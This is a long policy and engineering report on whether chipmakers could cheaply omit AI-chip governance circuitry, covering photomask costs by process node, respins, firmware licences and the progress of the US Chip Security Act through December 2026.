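# Mask-set and respin costs, and whether chipmakers could leave out governance circuitry

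## The argument and the chipmaking terms it uses

Governance circuitry is circuitry on a computer chip that lets an outside party verify or restrict the chip's use. Several proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would have governments require it on the processors that train and run large AI models, by law, as a condition of export or under a treaty. Such a requirement is a governance mandate. One objection is that anyone who dislikes the mandate can pay for a new set of photomasks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print a chip, and leave the circuitry out. For older generations of manufacturing technology, a full set costs a few million dollars or less.

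The price is real, but it covers one step in a long process. The strength of the objection depends on what the other steps cost and who has already paid for them.

### From source files to a working chip

The designer is the firm that holds a chip's source files and orders its fabrication. Its engineers begin by writing, in a specialised language, what each part of the chip should do at every tick of its clock. They rarely write all of it themselves, and often license blocks such as memory interfaces and small control processors from other companies. Software converts the description into a network of logic gates. In the next step, physical design, engineers and their tools give every gate a position and every wire a route. A verification team simulates the design throughout, because a mistake found after manufacture costs far more to fix.

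Physical design ties the chip to one process node, meaning a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, though the names no longer match any measured dimension. Mature nodes are 28nm and older; 16nm, 14nm and 12nm are intermediate; and 7nm and below are advanced and are used to make the leading AI processors. Each foundry (a company that fabricates chips for other firms) has its own design rules, and a designer who switches to another node, or to another foundry's version of the same node, has to redo much of the physical design.

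Once the layout passes its checks, the designer hands it over for mask-making and fabrication, a step called tape-out. A mask shop writes the layout onto plates called masks, using one or more for each layer. All the masks for one design make up the mask set, which for a modern chip contains dozens of plates. At the foundry, a lithography machine projects the first mask's pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch away or add material according to the pattern, and the process repeats with the next mask. The lower layers form the transistors, and the upper layers form the metal wiring between them. A wafer usually takes months to go through all these steps.

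The finished wafer holds many copies of the chip. The foundry or a contractor tests them, cuts them apart and packages them. Packaging means mounting each chip on a base that carries power and signals in and out. For AI processors, it also means joining the chip to stacks of fast memory, usually from a different manufacturer. The packaged chip still needs firmware, a circuit board and software that programmers are willing to use before anyone can do much with it.

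The first version of a chip often has faults, and the designer then orders a respin, a revised version that needs some or all of its masks remade. A fix that only reroutes wires may need just a few new metal-layer masks, while one that moves transistors usually needs most of the set remade. Removing a block of circuitry from an existing chip is also a respin, and the "few million dollars" in the objection is the price of the new masks.

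Masks belong to a larger category, non-recurring engineering cost (NRE), which is everything a maker pays once per design however many chips follow: labour, design tools, licensed blocks, masks and package design. Suppose a maker spends M on masks and E on the rest of the NRE, then makes N chips at a unit cost of u. The average cost of a chip is

(M + E) / N + u.

With M at $2 million and N at 10,000, the masks add $200 to each chip. If E were $50 million (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), it would add another $5,000. So knowing that M is low is of little use without knowing E, which varies enormously with the maker's starting point. A firm with working source files has already spent most of E. The useful quantity is therefore the cost of omission, which is the extra money and time a given maker needs, starting from what it already has, to get a working chip without the required circuits.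 Such a chip is an ungoverned variant if it does the same job as the governed one.

### What the circuits would do, and who could leave them out

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out the main functions of governance circuitry. The strictest is the operating licence. A security module on the chip checks for a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and stops the chip from working if the key lapses.

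Attestation is a cryptographic reply that proves a chip's identity or state to a verifier. In a typical scheme, the verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with a summary of its firmware, using a secret key it has had since manufacture, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

Usage metering builds on this by having the chip keep a trustworthy record of how much computation it has done. A developer could then, for instance, credibly report a training run above some legal threshold without handing over its data. CNAS would place this work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip whose reports the chip's user cannot falsify.

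Location checks rely on the speed of signals. As TechSpot, a technology news site, described the idea, a remote server exchanges messages with the chip over a secure channel and times the exchange. Tim Fist, a former engineer, said the method is accurate to the level of a country. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most about 100 kilometres between the chip and the server. If the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Network congestion can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

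Much of the hardware needed for these governance functions already exists. CNAS found many of the required features on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, where they serve commercial purposes such as keeping unauthorised apps off a phone. These versions were not built to withstand an attacker with money and physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. Governance functions would therefore probably share circuits with security features the designer wants anyway, which would make them harder to leave out.

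Leaving out the circuits works much better against licensing than against attestation. A chip with no licence module still runs, and so does one with no attestation key, but the chip with no key can't identify itself when queried. Any cloud customer, inspector or treaty partner who checks can therefore see that it isn't on the register.

The designer is technically best placed to leave out the governance circuitry, since it has the source files, the tools and the engineers who know the chip. It also has a legal address and a business to lose. A copier, meaning a party that wants an equivalent chip but does not lawfully hold the source files, has less to lose. However, it would have to pay for far more, because it needs a design before it can use masks.

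A foundry acting alone has the machines, the masks and the layout, and could run extra wafers, but those chips would still carry the governance circuits. To remove them, it would have to alter another firm's design without the source files. A foundry and a designer acting together have everything they need. A foundry and a copier together can manufacture the chips but still lack most of the design work. A government may be backing any of these parties, which changes what counts as expensive.

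### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. A mask set at a mature node is cheap.
2. An ungoverned variant costs little more than its masks.
3. The variant is useful enough that people want it.
4. Some foundry will fabricate it.
5. Its maker can sell it, or its owner can use it, without effective penalty.

Therefore governance mandates fail.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. If masks are cheap but the rest of the NRE is large, the second premise fails for a copier even if it holds for the original designer. The variant may be cheap to make but too slow or power-hungry to compete. If it is desirable, the foundries able to make it may still refuse because of their own governments or their largest customers. Or someone may make it, but reputable data centres may refuse to install it. CNAS, a proponent of on-chip mechanisms, thought they would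 also need ownership tracking and some form of inspection.

An argument that needs five premises to be true is also weaker than it seems to a reader who agrees with each in turn. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance.

The argument is less persuasive once it specifies which kind of chip it is about, because its first and third premises are in tension. Masks are cheap at mature nodes, but the processors that a mandate would cover are mostly made at advanced ones. A chipmaker that moves to 28nm for the low price gets an older kind of chip, not the same chip without a few circuits, and has to show that anyone wants it. Staying at the advanced node keeps the performance but gives up the low price.

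The argument doesn't strictly need its first premise, because a state that cares enough can pay for expensive masks. Refuting the argument also wouldn't show that mandates work, since owners might tamper with governed chips or smuggle them. Whether a mandate fails depends on its purpose. A mandate that a few determined buyers escape at high cost may still achieve most of what it was meant to do, but one meant to stop a single hostile government fails if that government escapes it.

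### What the law requires now

The nearest thing to a governance mandate in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which was still a bill as of 4 December 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 to combat the smuggling of AI chips to China. The original text defined a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware and physical measures as well as hardware, so the bill has never depended on special circuits (Representative Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*).

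A detailed later text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the congressman offered to the House version of the annual defence bill on 28 June. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require that exported AI chips have some mechanism for reliably verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Any of these could qualify:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories where the chips are installed;
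- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered or otherwise reliable company that it can account for all its chips (a company's statement, not the cryptographic reply described above);
- location checks by software or firmware, using signals to a trusted server;
- other methods that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone astray.

The amendment also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or apply the rules to chips inside the United States. The requirements do not cover companies that fabricate chips but do not design them. Nothing in the amendment makes hardware mechanisms compulsory, but "does not direct" is weaker than "forbids". The Secretary could require enhanced mechanisms after a further assessment, and these might include hardware.

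A new mask set would do very little to get a chipmaker around a rule like this. An auditor can count the processors in a Malaysian data centre whatever circuits are on them, and the amendment covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" products as well as those in the listed export categories. The worry behind the omission argument also appears elsewhere in the text. Huizenga would have the Secretary assess every year how foreign chips compare with American ones, and would allow a waiver of the requirements if, among other conditions, enough foreign chips outside the rules were on the market and other export powers had not dealt with the problem. The later assessments would also have to estimate the cost of circumventing the mechanisms at scale, which is nearly the same as estimating the cost of omission.

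Some supporters of chip controls think the bill has become too slow. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, compared the committee's March text with the 2025 original. The deadline for basic mechanisms had gone from 180 days to a year, and the deadline for assessing enhanced mechanisms from one year to two. Imposing the enhanced mechanisms had also become optional, with "shall" changed to "may". On Rehman's reading, they might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objected that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which gives smugglers time to move chips. That objection seems right, and the June amendment keeps the same wording.

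By July the bill had a route to passage through the defence bill. *Tech* (2026), an item on Senator Banks's office's site, reported that the Senate manager's amendment would include it alongside two other chip measures. The last holdout, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, first signalled support for the package on 3 December, according to Politico's reporting in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the three bills and that the final defence text could appear within the week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so inclusion would make enactment likely. Faisal described the chip security provision as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring,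 which fits the June wording, but the exact terms depended on the final text, which had not yet been released.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

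Foster's account is one politician's memory of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass, but other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, quoted Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 processors. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (young companies that rent out AI processors) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and uses server telemetry and signal delay to check whether they are where they should be.

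After that, it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, but a narrower objection remains. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first, and a system that works with cooperative customers may do worse against a smuggler. The Action Fund replied that a technology can't be validated at global scale if nobody is allowed to deploy it. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address smugglers.

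All of this concerns software on existing chips, but Foster wants to go further. His earlier plan, reported by Reuters, was to track chips after sale and to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. Newsroom America reported that Foster intends to return to licensing in the new year with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced processors, which a chip would have to verify before it could connect. Under such a law, a processor without the licensing circuit would be worth more to some buyers than one with it, and the cost of making a chip without it would start to matter.

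## What a mask set costs at each process node

The objection to mandates relies on one part of that cost, the new masks. Published prices for a full mask set range from about $43,000 at 250nm to about $40 million at 3nm, and serious estimates for the same node can differ by a factor of three.

### What the money pays for

Newer nodes need more masks, and each mask is harder to make. Tekmos, a Texas chip supplier, says in *Reducing the ASIC NRE* (undated) that its basic 180nm process has 24 mask layers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) assumed 70 for a 5nm chip in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. Some of the extra masks are for wiring, because each additional level of metal needs about two, one for the wires and one for the vertical connections between levels.

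Other masks are needed because most advanced optical lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm, which can't print very closely packed lines in one exposure. Foundries get round this with multiple patterning, in which they split one layer's pattern across two, three or four masks and print them in turn. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-software company D2S, said in a Semiconductor Engineering round table, *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, that some chips needed more than 100 masks before extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography arrived at around 7nm.

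EUV light has a much shorter wavelength, and one EUV exposure can replace three or four optical ones. But glass absorbs EUV light, so an EUV mask has to be a mirror made of special materials. Liu and colleagues put its price at five to eight times that of an optical mask. At that price, switching a layer to EUV reduces the number of masks but raises their total cost. The foundry still benefits because each wafer needs fewer passes through the machines. Fujimura said companies that can't get EUV machines, such as those in China, would have to consider triple or quadruple patterning to reach 7nm or below.

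Features smaller than the wavelength of the light print with rounded corners and shortened lines, so software has to distort the pattern to compensate before the mask is written. *关于深圳市龙图光罩股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复* (2026), a reply by the Shenzhen mask maker Longtu Photomask to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, describes how this correction becomes more complex at smaller nodes. Above 350nm there is no correction. Between 350nm and 130nm it follows fixed rules, and below 130nm it requires a simulation of the optics. At 40nm and 28nm the software also has to allow for errors in making the mask, such as those caused by electrons scattering as they hit the plate. At the leading edge, going from initial data preparation to finished masks typically takes two to three months, according to *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of AI processor.

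A laser or an electron beam then draws the pattern directly onto the plate. Longtu Photomask said this takes tens of minutes to more than ten hours per mask, making it the production bottleneck. Only a few companies, such as JEOL and NuFlare in Japan, make the electron-beam machines. Delivery takes 12 to 18 months, and buyers pay 30 to 50 per cent in advance. Longtu wants to raise up to 1.46 billion yuan (roughly $200 million) for a production line at 40nm to 28nm, with capacity for 15,000 masks.

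Much of the remaining work is checking. *Photomasks*, a set of university lecture slides by Baas, lists twelve steps in making a mask, five of which are measurement, inspection or repair. A flaw on a mask can reappear on every chip printed with that mask. For its 28nm line, Longtu needs equipment that measures the position of features with an error below 0.7nm.

Some masks also need an extra film. Below about 130nm, the openings in a mask are so close together that light from neighbouring openings interferes and partly exposes areas that should stay dark. The film on a phase-shift mask lets through about 6 per cent of the light in the opposite phase, which cancels the stray light. The mask shop has to repeat the writing, developing and etching to make one of these masks.

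According to Longtu Photomask, only a few critical layers require the highest grade of mask, and customers save money by ordering lower grades for the rest. A 28nm set therefore consists largely of masks that would suit older nodes. Costs also vary between masks in Liu and colleagues' 5nm estimates. They priced a full set at about $30 million, and their totals for 16 related chips imply that ten upper wiring masks account for only about $2.3 million of it.

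### Published estimates

Foundries rarely publish what they charge for masks, so the estimates come from buyers, cost modellers and people who talk to them. The earliest estimates in the table below are three round numbers that Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, gave at a forum in November 2016, as reproduced by Baas. Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues compiled the fullest series for *Moonwalk* (2017), a study of when custom data-centre chips are worth designing. They drew their technology data from their own design tools, online technical disclosures and interviews with industry experts, and interpolated to fill gaps.

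Lankshear wrote *The Economics of ASICs* (2019) as head of EnSilica, which designs custom chips for other companies. *Economics in the 3D Era* (Jones) uses the 2020 cost model of the consultancy IC Knowledge. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) gives only orders of magnitude. The most recent figures are from Liu and colleagues, *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025), and *A single stack of glass plates for one advanced chip design* (Rojas, 2026).

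| Node | Papermaster, in Baas (2016) | Khazraee and colleagues (2017) | Lankshear (2019) | Jones (2020) | SemiAnalysis (2022) | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250nm | | $65,000 | | $43,000 | | |
| 180nm | | $105,000 | under $100,000 | | | |
| 130nm | | $290,000 | | | | |
| 90nm | | $560,000 | | $165,000 | hundreds of thousands | |
| 65nm | | $700,000 | $500,000 | | hundreds of thousands | |
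| 40nm | | $1.25m | $800,000 | | | |
| 28nm | $2m | $2.25m | $1.5m | $1.2m | over $1m | $2m–3m (Li) |
| 16/14nm | $4m | $5.7m | | | | |
| 7nm | $8m–10m | | | $10.5m | over $10m | |
| 5nm | | | | | | about $30m (Liu and colleagues) |
| 3nm | | | | | towards $40m | $20m–30m (Rojas) |

Much of the disagreement among 28nm estimates comes from their dates, because a mask set gets cheaper as its node ages. The estimates from 2016 and 2017 are $2 million and $2.25 million, Lankshear's is $1.5 million, and Jones's, from 2020, is $1.2 million. Lankshear said the price of a 28nm set had halved since its introduction, and the price of a 55nm or 65nm set had fallen to about a third of its original level. AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Wafer Mask Costs*, which draws on prices from the company's network, attributes the decline to maturing production, market demand and competition.

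At 90nm, the figure from Khazraee and colleagues is more than three times Jones's. Age doesn't explain the difference, because 90nm was already an old process by 2017. Khazraee and colleagues assumed nine metal layers wherever the process supported them, which explains part of the gap. A designer who can manage with six would save about six masks. A large difference remains, probably because the two figures cover different things. Jones's comes from a model of manufacturing costs and may leave out some of the margin that a small customer pays.

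Negotiation must also account for some of the spread. AnySilicon warns that mask prices vary with production volume, and a company that buys many thousands of wafers a year can presumably bargain better than a start-up ordering one lot. None of these sources reproduces a contract.

Another weakness of the figures for the newest nodes is that some were forecasts. Papermaster gave his 7nm price before anyone was making 7nm chips in volume, though it turned out close to Jones's. SemiAnalysis wrote that 3nm sets would "begin to push into the $40M range" when that node was just starting.

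### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The estimates up to 2022 are out of date, and the newer ones are no better. Li's range of $2 million to $3 million for 28nm is higher than the prices from 2019 and 2020, which could mean that the decline has stopped or reversed. However, Li uses this range to estimate the cost of a chip tested only in simulation and on reprogrammable hardware. The paper is also inconsistent about volume, giving the same unit cost of $52 for 10,000 chips in one place and for more than 100,000 in another.

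Rojas, writing for the news site GCN, priced a 3nm set of 60 to 100 masks at $20 million to $30 million. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Liu and colleagues of $30 million at 5nm, since the newer node should cost more. Rojas attributed the figures loosely to suppliers and software vendors, so they are at best a rough guide. Rojas also priced a single EUV mask at $300,000 to $500,000 and a single mask at a mature node at $10,000 to $50,000. At those mature-node prices, a 28nm set of 40 masks (a number chosen for illustration) would cost $400,000 to $2 million, which roughly agrees with the older estimates.

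There are reasons to expect mask prices at mature nodes to rise. *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says* (Wang, 2026) reported that growing AI demand and limited capacity were pushing memory manufacturers to send conventional mask work to outside suppliers, while keeping their most advanced EUV masks in-house. In China, Longtu Photomask listed more than a dozen foundry projects adding capacity at around 28nm and 40nm, while the country still bought nearly all its masks for those nodes from foreign-owned suppliers. New mask makers such as Longtu should eventually push prices down. Longtu said domestic competition had already begun to show at 130nm and above.

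Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers*, described a plan by the foundry TSMC and the lithography company ASML to replace the standard 6-inch mask with a 12-inch one for the next generation of EUV machines. TSMC intends to have a pilot line by 2031 and be fully ready by 2033. The larger masks will probably cost more at first, which would widen the cost gap between new nodes and old ones.

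### The cost per chip

In the earlier formula for the average cost of a chip, the masks' share is M / N. With the 28nm price of $2.25 million from Khazraee and colleagues, masks add $225 to each of 10,000 chips and $22.50 to each of 100,000. The choice of estimate matters less than the choice of volume:

| Mask-set price | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2m (28nm, Jones) | $1,200 | $120 | $12 |
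| $2.25m (28nm, Khazraee and colleagues) | $2,250 | $225 | $22.50 |
| $3m (28nm, top of Li's range) | $3,000 | $300 | $30 |
| $10.5m (7nm, Jones) | $10,500 | $1,050 | $105 |
| $30m (5nm, Liu and colleagues) | $30,000 | $3,000 | $300 |

N should count only chips that work. If 60 per cent of them pass their tests, the $225 becomes $375.

According to Jones, when the cost of the masks is spread across each run, a 28nm wafer from a run of 100 costs about five times as much as one from a run of 100,000. At 7nm, it costs 18 times as much. A hundred wafers hold roughly 6,000 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, before any losses.

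Masks add the most to the cost of each chip when orders are very small. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant on the Semiconductor Engineering panel, mentioned a client whose customer made chips for the military. There are only 19 B-2 bombers, so upgrading the whole fleet would take 19 chips plus replacements. At $2.25 million a set, the masks alone would cost about $118,000 per chip, not counting the replacements.

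The same sum is small next to the price of a fleet of AI processors. Liu and colleagues priced 10,000 H100s at $300 million, or $30,000 each. Even a $30 million mask set at 5nm would add 10 per cent to the price of each chip if spread over 10,000 chips, and 1 per cent if spread over 100,000. Optical masks also wear out slowly. For a 130nm car component selling at least 40,000 units a month, Lankshear assumed a mask life of nine years, or more than four million chips.

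### Sharing masks, and doing without them

A designer who wants only a few chips has three main ways to avoid buying a full mask set. The most common is a shared run, also called a shuttle or multi-project wafer, in which a foundry puts several customers' designs on the same masks and divides the cost among them. Tekmos described a shared area of 20mm by 20mm, typically divided into squares of 5mm by 5mm. It estimated that a square costs about an eighth of the combined price of a mask set and one lot of wafers. Each customer gets one wafer, with 50 to 100 untested chips.

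Universities can afford places on shared runs. The Technical University of Denmark paid about €15,000 for a slot at 130nm, according to *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026). The German research institute IHP advertised a 130nm run for November 2025 at €1,500 per square millimetre, falling to €1,000 if enough customers joined. Its basic offer was 20 unpackaged chips, delivered after about six months. At those rates, a 25mm² design costs €25,000 to €37,500, or €1,250 to €1,875 per chip. EUROPRACTICE, a European service that books places on such runs, lists standard prices of €640 per square millimetre for a 350nm process and €1,650 for a 180nm one.

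Shared runs are also available at advanced nodes, but not at short notice. EUROPRACTICE's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) set a 23 December reservation deadline for the April run at 7nm, with chips expected around 6 August, four months after tape-out. EUROPRACTICE's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* describes several TSMC runs as "extremely loaded" and warns of waiting lists.

The discount for sharing a mask depends on the chip being small, and AI processors are about as large as a chip can be. *CATCH*, an open-source cost model (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), charges each design on a shared mask according to the fraction of the printable area it occupies. A 25mm² chip takes up 3 per cent of the standard 858mm² area (26mm by 33mm), while the H100, at 814mm², takes up 95 per cent, so its designer would save almost nothing by sharing. Similarly, at EUROPRACTICE's list price for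 180nm, a 65mm² chip costs about €107,000, close to the price of an entire mask set at that node.

Shared runs also limit quantity. Fraunhofer IIS's *Foundry Services* offers up to 50 samples from a shared run, or 100 to 1,000 chips with extra wafers, and moves customers to their own masks for production lots. Tekmos put the practical maximum at a few hundred. These quantities are enough to test a design, but an AI developer may need tens of thousands of processors.

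The second option is a multi-layer mask, which puts four layers of one design on a single plate. According to Tekmos, this cuts mask costs by up to 75 per cent, but each wafer takes four times as long to expose, and large foundries may not offer it. The company estimated that a full mask set becomes cheaper at about 35 wafers, or some 35,000 chips measuring 5mm by 5mm. Each layer has only a quarter of the plate, about 215mm² of printable area, so a chip the size of an H100 wouldn't fit.

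The third is to use no masks and draw the circuit directly on the wafer with an electron beam. The hourly rate is low. The Swiss Nanoscience Institute's *2026 price list for NFLab services for for-profit external customers* (2026) lists CHF 50 an hour for its 100-kilovolt machine, plus CHF 150 an hour for staff. But direct writing is slow because the beam must draw the whole pattern again on every wafer, whereas a mask takes hours to write once and can then print its pattern on thousands of wafers.

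The time direct writing would take can be estimated roughly from the time it takes to write a mask, assumed here to average five hours. Masks carry the pattern at four times its final size in each direction, so writing it at actual size on the wafer covers a sixteenth of the area and, by a rule Fujimura used, takes a sixteenth of the time. A 300mm wafer has room for about 60 full-size chips, so one layer would take about 19 hours and forty layers about a month. A hundred wafers, holding about 6,000 chips, would take one machine more than eight years. Real machines differ a great deal, but direct writing would have to be several hundred times faster than this to supply a fleet.

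Cheaper maskless tools use patterned light and are much coarser. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (2025) describes a machine with about $3,000 of materials, while a commercial instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars. The machine's resolution is around 2 micrometres, which was the size of features on commercial chips in about 1980.

### How much cheaper older masks are

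Mask sets at mature nodes are cheap, so the first premise of the omission argument is true. A 28nm set costs between $1 million and $3 million, a 65nm set less than $1 million, and a 180nm set about $100,000. The sources make different assumptions, so it is safest to compare nodes within a single source. A 7nm set costs four to five times as much as a 28nm set according to Papermaster, and almost nine times as much according to Jones. If Liu and colleagues are right, a 5nm set costs ten to 25 times as much as a 28nm set.

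The 28nm price could easily be wrong by a factor of two, especially since there is so little recent evidence. The premise would be false only if the price were wrong by about a factor of ten, which is very unlikely.

Still, masks are also cheap at advanced nodes compared with the chips they print, so the premise supports the argument less than it appears to. A buyer of 100,000 processors at $30,000 each spends $3 billion. Replacing a $30 million mask set with a $2 million one saves that buyer $280 a chip, less than 1 per cent. Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron told the Semiconductor Engineering panel that masks are not commonly the only reason for deciding against something. Levinson said that companies with high volumes and high prices were still moving to each new node.

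The price difference would matter most to an organization that can afford $2 million but not $30 million, such as a start-up or a university laboratory. That organization would still have to pay the rest of the NRE, which Lankshear put at several times to low tens of times the mask cost.

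## What it costs the original designer to leave the circuitry out

A designer with a working chip pays only for the change needed to leave governance circuitry out. The designer can omit the circuitry from the start, remove it from a finished design, or build it in and never switch it on. Only removing it from a finished design requires a respin.

### Omission without new masks

Leaving the circuitry out from the start adds nothing to mask costs, because the designer has to buy a set for its new chip either way. It also avoids the hardening work, which CNAS estimated would take 18 months to four years. The designer may not need a new chip at all, because a foundry could keep making processors that predate a mandate. Those processors lack some or all of the required circuits, and their masks already exist. A designer that wants to sell a governed version in some countries and an ungoverned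 one in others would pay more, because it needs two versions of every mask on which the designs differ.

Governance functions held in firmware don't need special masks. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an operating licence that a manufacturer could add to existing processors through an update. The licence is a small file that names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. When the chip starts up, its firmware checks that the regulator signed the file and that the chip hasn't used it before. The firmware then counts down the allowance and stops the chip at zero until a new licence arrives. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the security features this requires. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

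Because the licence check is so quick to add, leaving it out would also cost little. The chip accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection blocks versions older than a stored minimum. These features stop an owner from going back to firmware without the licence check, but they don't constrain the manufacturer, which signs the firmware and sets the minimum. To make an ungoverned variant, the manufacturer would prepare, test and sign a second version of the firmware. The wafers would be identical, so it wouldn't need a new mask set.

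The same is true of circuits that are on the chip but never activated. Chipmakers commonly sell one design with different features enabled for different customers. When Intel found a security bug in its Sapphire Rapids server processor, some customers were already running unaffected chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Talks Sapphire Rapids Respin, Granite Rapids Power-On, AWS Deal* suggested that Intel might have turned off certain features in those chips.

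The measures closest to adoption in the United States are in this group. The June text of the Chip Security Act would accept software and firmware, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software. Whether such measures work depends on whether anyone checks what the manufacturer ships. Attestation is only a partial check, because a verifier typically relies on the manufacturer's own records to interpret the chip's reply.

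### Full and metal-only respins

If the circuitry is in the hardware and no setting disables it, the designer needs either a full respin or a metal-only one, which keeps the transistor masks and replaces only wiring masks.

*Reap What You Sow* (Chang, Markov and Bertacco, 2008) explains that reusing the transistor masks saves a lot of money, because they have the finest features and cost the most. To prepare for reuse, designers scatter unconnected spare logic gates across the chip. If a fault is found later, they can rewire the chip to bypass the faulty gates and use spares. At the time, spares made up as much as 1 per cent of the cells in a processor.

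The number of masks in a metal-only respin depends on the size of the change and how skillfully the wiring is rerouted. Chien, Peng and colleagues, in *Mask-Cost-Aware ECO Routing*, tested a method for reusing old wiring on three industrial designs at 55nm. Each design had 11 wiring masks, six for metal layers and five for vias, the vertical connections between those layers.

| Connections to reroute | Wiring masks changed, new method | Wiring masks changed, commercial tool |
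|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 9 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 68 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Neither method produced a manufacturable layout for the largest change. The new method left 104 design-rule violations and the commercial tool left 588. Chang and colleagues say a full set has 20 to 40 masks, so three masks are 8 to 15 per cent of a set and 11 are 28 to 55 per cent. Their share of the cost is smaller, because wiring masks are cheaper.

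*Efficient and Low-Cost Metal Revision Techniques for Post Silicon Repair* (Lee and Shin, 2014) puts the cost of a full revision at millions of dollars and that of a metal revision at tens of thousands. The gap is probably narrower at advanced nodes. Under the SemiAnalysis article on mask costs, one reader with industry experience commented that most respins affect only a few masks. Another replied that the lower metal layers now need such fine patterns that a respin costs nearly as much as a new set. The comments are anonymous, but both could be right. Liu and colleagues estimate that at 5nm the ten upper wiring masks account for only about 8 per cent of a $30 million set, so the price of a metal-only respin depends heavily on how far down the changes go.

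To disable a self-contained governance block, a designer could change only the metal wiring around it and leave its transistors in place. Removing the transistors to reclaim the space would require a full respin. A full respin may also be necessary if the block connects to many parts of the chip. Chang and colleagues warned that extensive changes can make a metal-only fix difficult or impossible.

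The designer may be planning a respin anyway. An industry speaker quoted by Aycinena (2014) considered it economically desirable for a new chip to go through one or two revisions of all layers and a couple of metal-only revisions. A designer that removes the governance circuitry during one of those revisions may need few or no additional masks.

### Why a deletion still takes months

Removing something from a chip affects whatever was connected to it. Design rules require metal around each via, so removing even one via along with its metal can change up to three masks. Chien and colleagues avoided this by removing only the via and leaving the metal. When the designer deletes a whole block, other circuits may still wait for a signal from it or share its clock and power supply, and firmware may stop if the block doesn't respond. The designer would also have to separate the block from any ordinary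 security features that share its circuits, such as the firmware check at start-up. Moving wires also changes how long signals take to arrive.

Engineers therefore have to repeat much of the original verification. They can reuse their old tests, so this takes much less work than verifying a new chip, but they can't test only the part they changed. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though every block passed its own tests, because the fault lies in how hardware, firmware, power and security features interact.

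In 2011, Intel found a fault in a chipset that connected PC processors to disk drives. According to *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011), the cause was one transistor left over from an earlier design. The chip no longer needed it, and Intel had set its voltage too high. Intel fixed the fault by cutting off the transistor's power. This was about the smallest deletion possible and didn't change what the chip did, but it still required a metal respin.

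Intel had started manufacturing the corrected version by the time it announced the fault on 31 January. It expected to deliver the first chips in late February and return to full volume in April. So a trivial change would take at least a month to reach customers and two months or more to reach full supply, even though Intel had its own factories and strong reason to hurry. An earlier revision had introduced the fault, which was not in the first version of the chip.

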